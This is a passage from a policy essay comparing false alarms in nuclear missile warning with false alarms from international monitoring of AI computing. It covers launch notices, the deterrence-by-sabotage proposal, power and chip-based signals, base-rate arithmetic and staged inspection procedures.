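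The Moscow centre never opened. Disputes about taxes and legal liability held it up, and relations later became too poor for the project to recover.

Forden was sceptical of the centre even before it failed, mainly because he thought Russia would never trust the United States to report its own attack. Writing for PBS, he also noted that the chosen site was an old schoolhouse nearly an hour from central Moscow, and that Russians familiar with the talks saw no military significance in it. American officials admitted that, had the centre existed in 1995, it would only have made it easier to pass on the notice of the launch.

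The last point is right, and asking over the hotline has the same problem. But Forden was too dismissive about 1995, when Norway's notice needed to reach the warning officers. American data would also have been more believable for a launch from a third country, because the United States would usually have had no reason to lie about it.

### What remains in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. When it was working, it gave each side inspections, regular data on the other's forces, and a commission that met at least twice a year, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Losing these makes it harder to tell an unusual movement of forces from a routine one, but probably has little direct effect on judging a missile warning. Most of the damage came before the treaty expired, because Russia stopped sending treaty data and notifications in 2023 and the United States then withheld its own.

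The 1971 agreement has no expiry date, and the 1976 protocol lasts as long as that agreement does. The launch-notification agreement also still operates. According to RTHK's *Russia tests 'world's most powerful missile system'* (2026), Russia said it had notified the United States before testing its Sarmat ICBM in May 2026. The leaders' direct link is harder to assess. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman said a secure line existed but was not then in use.

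Some proposals would extend these arrangements. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, recommends restoring US-Russian notices of exercises and nuclear force movements. Such notices would do little about a faulty chip, but could keep one side from mistaking the other's exercise for a response to its own alert. In August 2026 the United States, Ukraine and 39 other countries called for advance notice of ballistic missile launches, according to Шульга (*США, Україна та ще 39 країн закликали заздалегідь інформувати про пуски*). Moskva 24 reported that they want at least 24 hours' notice (*Более 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о запусках баллистических ракет*, 2026).

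The United States and China have much less. They have telephone links between their leaders and defence officials, but China has not always answered. Its defence minister declined a call in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. No agreement requires the two countries to notify each other of missile tests. China gave some notice before firing an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024, and it has had a notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it does not seem to object to notification in principle.

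China and the United States last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue the talks, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promise is one sentence of the declaration in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). A launch-notification agreement would be an obvious first topic, because the American and Russian one already works and requires no inspections.

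### Which errors each measure addresses

| Measure | Computer fault or stray test data | Natural event | Real rocket that is not an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible precautions | Protect forces during the check, but may alarm the other side | The same | The same |
| Missiles off high alert | Leaves hours or days to find the fault | Leaves time for other sensors to report | Leaves time for the rocket to land |
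| Waiting for detonations | Prevents a launch | Prevents a launch | Prevents a launch, unless the rocket carries a nuclear weapon by accident |
| Hotline and the 1976 codes | Little help, since the other side can only deny an attack | Little help, for the same reason | Useful if the owner can describe the object |
| 1988 launch notices | No help | No help | Very useful for announced missile tests |
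| Joint warning centre | Some help, if officers trust the other side's data | Some help, on the same condition | Useful, especially for launches by third countries |

Information from another country mostly helps identify real rockets. Soviet officials could not have told NORAD that one of NORAD's chips had failed, and Petrov's superiors would have had little reason to believe an American assurance that the flashes over Montana were sunlight.

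Extra time helps with every kind of false alarm, and a government can create it without another country's agreement. This matters most between the United States and China, which have few ways to exchange information quickly and, according to the Pentagon, may soon both be able to launch on warning.

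## Handling alerts from the monitoring of AI computing

Governments may want to watch each other's AI projects, as they watch for missiles, to learn of a threat while they can still respond. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. This requires large buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders may notice. Compute monitoring means watching chips, data centres, power use or cloud records for signs of large or forbidden AI training. Like missile warning, it will sometimes raise false alarms.

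A government could use monitoring results to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement to limit or declare its largest training runs. Without an agreement, it could use them to decide whether to attack the rival's project.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known proposal for threatening such attacks, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They worry that a country with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might develop weapons its rivals could not resist, and might even find a way to disable their nuclear forces. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before this happened, and that if every power expects this, none should bid for dominance. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

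The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and eventually to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and so might improve very quickly.

Under this proposal, a state threatens to act on a judgment about what a rival is about to achieve, whereas nuclear deterrence usually relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. In that respect the proposal is closer to launch on warning, because a false alarm could lead directly to an attack.

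Critics doubt that governments can observe one another well enough to do this safely. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes both false alarms and missed advances. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service. They might also track chips and data centres carefully but miss a better algorithm. Something like this happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior US officials said it had surprised them.

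*Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI, an American research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues that the proposal is partly circular. Governments are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. The threshold for sabotage is also hard to recognise because AI is taking over research gradually, so a project may not cross it on any particular day. MIRI would set the threshold much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could observe that more easily, but many harmless projects would cross the threshold too.

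The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt this doctrine. They want to reduce the errors through talks and inspections. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the power grid to test the limit. They write that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

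The reply about visibility is right if governments would sabotage each other's projects anyway, since agreed steps and inspections should then make mistakes less likely. But if governments would otherwise hesitate, preparing officials to attack based on intelligence reports makes false alarms more dangerous. There is little evidence either way. MIRI noted in 2025 that, apart from export restrictions, nobody had yet observed governments threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects.

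The reply about red lines is less convincing for false alarms. A vague line can still deter, because a rival that doesn't know where it is may stay well back, but it is much less useful to an analyst who has to decide whether an alert shows that someone has crossed it.

The threat could also become more dangerous over time. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats physical attacks as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if companies and governments protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes will remain. A false alarm that might have led to a cyberattack could then lead to a war.

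Some more recent proposals are meant to make a rival's progress less frightening. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the United States more resilient, so that a rival who reached human-level AI first would gain less from it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both proposals are associated with RAND. Resilience could give a country less reason to act on the first alert, as submarines do for nuclear forces, because the country would expect to survive a rival's lead. But resilience is harder to establish than the survivability of submarines, because nobody knows what a superintelligent rival could do.

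*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more limited bargain in which the United States and China would each declare their largest training runs in advance and accept some monitoring. Each would get warning of the other's progress, but the agreement would not limit AI development. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that expects its lead to be decisive gains little by warning its rival.

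### What might set off a false alarm

Most of the equipment for monitoring AI computing does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check what large data centres are doing. Chips could keep records of their own work, devices could sample the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters could measure the chips from outside. The other three ways rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These could start sooner than the technical methods, which still need a lot of research and testing.

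The table gives an innocent cause of a false alarm for each of the main signals. They are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

| Kind of error | Signal | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Chip sales records | A distributor and its customer both report the same shipment, so the chips count twice |
| Bad data | Chip location checks | A slow network connection makes a chip appear to be abroad |
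| Bad data | On-chip records | Rounding makes an honest rerun of the work differ from the record |
| Ordinary computing that looks like training | Power | A company tests a finished model in bulk, repeating the same cycle for days |
| Ordinary computing that looks like training | Heat | A weather centre runs its forecasting computers at full capacity |
| Ordinary computing that looks like training | Satellite images | New halls and cooling units serve a popular chatbot |
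| Real large training misread in purpose | Cloud reports | A customer rents thousands of chips to train a weather model |

Missile warning has had roughly the same kinds of error. NORAD's faulty chip produced bad data, sunlight over Montana probably looked like missiles, and the Norwegian rocket was real but harmless.

Location checks, for example, might produce bad data. A chip can show roughly where it is by replying to a server at a known location. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a busy network slows the round trip, each extra millisecond raises that limit by about 100 kilometres. A chip near a border could easily appear to be on the wrong side of it.

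An inspector might check on-chip records by rerunning a sample of the recorded work and comparing the results. The results can differ even when the records are accurate, because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 101. Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove such differences fairly easily, for instance by using whole numbers.

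Hardware errors are rarer. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips could still average up to about 26 a year. Repeating the calculation would expose nearly all of them.

### When ordinary computing looks like training

Power use is one of the more promising signals because an outsider can measure it without trusting the chips. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls with this cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows the cycle even when its timing drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for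 each five-minute recording.

Other work can produce a rhythm similar to the one the software detects. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk testing of models, servers that process users' prompts under steady load, and programs that have nothing to do with AI. When the researchers measured a single chip, the card's own power management added a regular signal of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, which is within the range the software searches. They suggest keeping a list of the known harmless rhythms at each site, as astronomers do when they search for gravitational waves.

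The results for whole data centres come from simulated data, because measurements from real ones are mostly private. In other research, a fast probe on a single chip's power cable separated training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. That is encouraging, but the result may not carry over to a meter at the edge of a data centre, which records the combined power of thousands of chips.

Less frequent power readings reveal less about what a data center is computing. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks in hourly readings like a large, fairly steady industrial load, and it can last from several days to months. Cryptocurrency mining can produce a similar load. Thermal images are also limited, since they can show that a building is giving off heat but not what its computers are calculating.

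Satellite images can help find undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats a site with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, as large enough to detect. This figure comes from a single open-source analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest size that can be detected. Once a site is found, its purpose may still be unclear, because data centres that train models can look much like those that serve customers.

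An honest operator can also appear to have computing power it cannot account for. Suppose an inspector uses power readings to estimate how much work the chips could have done, assuming they run at 50 per cent of their theoretical speed. If the software is poorly written and they reach only 35 per cent, nearly a third of the expected work will be missing from the operator's records, as if someone had used the chips secretly. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what operators achieve in practice and helping inefficient ones improve.

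### When the training is real

A cloud company may correctly report that a customer is training a very large model. The customer might be a weather service, or a company whose government declared the training run months earlier in a notice that never reached the analysts. The Norwegian launch notice probably failed in much the same way.

Knowing the purpose of a training run is less reassuring than knowing the purpose of the rocket was in 1995. A research rocket heading north was no danger to Moscow, so the alarm ended once officers knew what it was. AI models are more general. As MIRI points out, a model trained to write software will probably also be better at AI research, and even its developers may not be able to predict how much better. A rival could therefore have good reason to worry even if the developers described the purpose of their training run truthfully.

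A false alarm is harder to define when a government is looking for a "bid for dominance" than when an agreement forbids undeclared runs above a certain size. Inspectors can at least establish whether a run was undeclared and how large it was, but two well-informed analysts might agree about every fact of a suspected bid for dominance and still disagree about whether the alarm was false.

### An example with 2,000 sites

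Suppose inspectors monitor 2,000 data centres, two of them running forbidden training. Their monitor flags 95 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of honest sites. On average, it will flag 1.9 violators (0.95 × 2) and about 20 honest sites (0.01 × 1,998). By Bayes' rule, a flagged site has about a 9 per cent chance of being a violator, even though the monitor classifies about 99 per cent of sites correctly.

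The table shows the effect of acting only when a second signal of equal quality agrees.

| Evidence required | Violators flagged | Honest sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Two signals with unrelated errors | 1.8 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Two signals, with half the false alarms recurring in the second | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

Requiring a second, independent signal removes nearly all the false alarms and misses few additional violations. But if half the false alarms also appear in the second signal, about ten honest sites remain flagged. For example, an honest company testing a model in bulk would use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, so a thermal image would seem to confirm the alert from the power meter.

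Even 90 per cent would be poor grounds for an attack. A government that sabotaged every site flagged by both independent signals would hit at least one compliant site in nearly a fifth of its sweeps.

The chance that a flagged site is a violator depends heavily on how many violators there are, which nobody would know in advance. With 20 violators instead of two, a site flagged by one signal would have about a 49 per cent chance of being a violator. A suspicious government and a trusting one could therefore read the same alert very differently. They could not settle their disagreement by counting alerts, because the monitor would flag about 20 sites even with no violators, and that total would often vary by four or five from one sweep to the next, enough to hide the effect of two real violations.

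The false-alarm rate must also be stated for a period of time. At a rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute recording, 2,000 honest sites would produce about 5,760 false alerts a day. To avoid this, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from many recordings and raised an alarm only when the combined evidence was strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, this method raised three false alarms. If it also raised three false alarms in the example and caught both violators, two of the five flagged sites would be violators.

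Combining recordings works well against random errors, which tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help when an innocent cause is constant. For example, a company that runs the same bulk tests every day produces the same suspicious rhythm every day, and a longer recording only makes the false alarm look more certain.

### Where the missile comparison holds and where it fails

Nuclear early-warning systems and the monitoring of AI computing both look for rare events, so most of their alarms will be false. In both, two sources can be wrong for the same reason, and officials who are already afraid will believe an alarm more readily.

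The most obvious difference is that analysts would have more time to check an alert than NORAD's officers, who had minutes. Baker and colleagues are concerned with computing that uses thousands of chips for months, so analysts would usually have days or weeks. They might have much less time if AI research were suddenly automated. Hendrycks and Khoja report that one critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could take only days to weeks.

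Having more time doesn't guarantee that officials will use it well. In 2002 the CIA judged that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and in March 2003 international inspectors told the UN Security Council that they were unlikely to be for centrifuges. The invasion began less than two weeks later. After the war, investigators confirmed that the tubes were for rockets. The purchase was real, and the US government had months to examine it but had largely made up its mind.

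*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to produce an intelligence report that spring. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. The title is too strong, because stopping the ship would not necessarily have started a war. The military also had far more time to check the report than NORAD ever had to check an alarm, because a ship takes days or weeks to reach port.

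A false missile alarm also ends by itself within about half an hour, when no warheads land. An alarm about a secret AI project has no such end point, because a government that finds nothing after six months may conclude either that the project doesn't exist or that it looked in the wrong place.

Missile warning also has physical signatures that experts on both sides accept, such as the heat of a rocket motor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart with radiation detectors because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. No test for whether an AI model is dangerous is as widely accepted. A test for large training runs is easier to agree on, but even Kimpson's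 power rhythm can come from other work.

Governments have also had little practice handling alerts from compute monitoring, whereas American missile-warning officers evaluated possible threats every week or so and learned what ordinary false alarms looked like. *How to Catch a GPU* covers how to detect a violation but doesn't settle how to respond to one.

The most dangerous difference from nuclear warning may be the incentive to act early. A president who waits for nuclear explosions can still retaliate from submarines, but a government that waits until its rival has superintelligence might have no effective response. Arnold describes how this could lead each side to attack first because it expects the other to. Covert sabotage also seems much less risky than firing a missile, and officials might hope that nobody would trace it to them. They might therefore act on weaker evidence than any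 president would accept for a nuclear launch. However, a mistaken cyberattack on a data centre would do far less harm than a mistaken launch if it didn't escalate.

### From an alert to a response

The extra time allows a slower and more thorough procedure than the one for missile warnings. Governments would need to agree on much of it before the first alert.

1. Look at the raw data. Analysts should confirm that the sensor was working and compare the readings with the known innocent patterns at that site. A shipment that someone counted twice may come to light within hours. The analysts also need permission to reject the alert, as missile-warning officers do.
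2. Find a second source that the likely innocent cause would not affect. If bulk testing might explain the power readings, interviews with staff or samples of the data passing between chips would be more useful than a thermal image. Whistleblowers can help too, although Baker and colleagues note that rewards might tempt some to invent violations. They suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report.
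3. Ask the other side for an explanation. A denial over a hotline is nearly worthless while missiles may be in flight, but a data centre's operator can support an answer with records that the analysts can check. Baker and colleagues recommend a permanent commission of experts to handle such questions, as some arms control agreements have had.
4. Inspect the site. Inspectors could count the chips, interview more of the staff and rerun more of the recorded work. If the doubts remained, they could ask to examine the operator's code directly.
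5. Take measures that can be reversed. In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let the inspecting side demand that the other switch off some or all of its AI chips during the investigation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a complete shutdown could be very costly, because AI may be supporting critical services. Stopping only the suspicious work would be better, if inspectors can confirm that it has stopped.

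A case from nuclear testing shows how such a procedure can succeed. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a seismic signal came from a secret nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya, in the Russian Arctic. Further analysis placed the source under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. By November a panel of experts had concluded that the event was not a nuclear explosion.

Inspection is likely to be the hardest step to negotiate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In the example with 2,000 sites, if half the false alarms recurred, a single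 sweep would leave about 12 sites to inspect, which is more than either side proposed in 1963 for a whole year.

AI inspections could expose even more valuable secrets, such as training methods that a rival could copy. Daley suggests managed access, which limits what inspectors can see, and adds that better analysis both eases and worsens the problem. Software that can find more evidence of a violation in a set of records can also find more of the operator's secrets. A partial remedy is for a computer that both sides trust to analyse the records and report only whether the operator has complied. But if that report were wrong, it would give analysts little information to work with.

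### Does delay favour a violator?

The main objection to this procedure is that a violator could keep training while inspectors ask questions. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much time inspectors would have. In the model, two countries agree to stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips, with computing power doubling every six months. At the start, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level. Two years into the pause, it would have 16 times as much computing power and need only 5.74 months.

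An investigation lasting two months would therefore take a sixth of that time at the start and more than a third of it two years later. The leader also needs time to respond afterwards. In Gan's main example, the agreement is no longer worth its cost after about 19 months, because deterring a violation requires too much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. The figures are illustrative and depend on assumptions about how countries catch up, but the general point is convincing: a fixed schedule for investigations could be safe when an agreement begins and too slow a few years later.

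A temporary pause would solve much of the problem at sites that inspectors know about. If the suspicious work stops while they check, the violator gains nothing from the delay. When time is short, the pause could begin before the inspection, just as SAC started its bombers' engines before anyone had confirmed an attack. If the 12 flagged sites were paused for two months, about ten innocent companies would each lose two months of work, so an agreement should probably include compensation.

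If the rival government refused a pause or an inspection, that would be some evidence of a violation, and inspectors under nuclear agreements may treat a refusal that way. The evidence is weaker the more often an honest government would also refuse. An honest government might refuse fairly often if the data centre did secret military work, which is a reason to agree on rules for such sites beforehand.

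Delay remains a serious problem when the suspected site is hidden or the rival will not cooperate, because no one can then confirm that the work has stopped. Governments could still take reversible measures, such as suspending chip sales. Sabotage should come much later, if at all, because even when it does no permanent damage, it can provoke retaliation before anyone discovers that the alarm was false.
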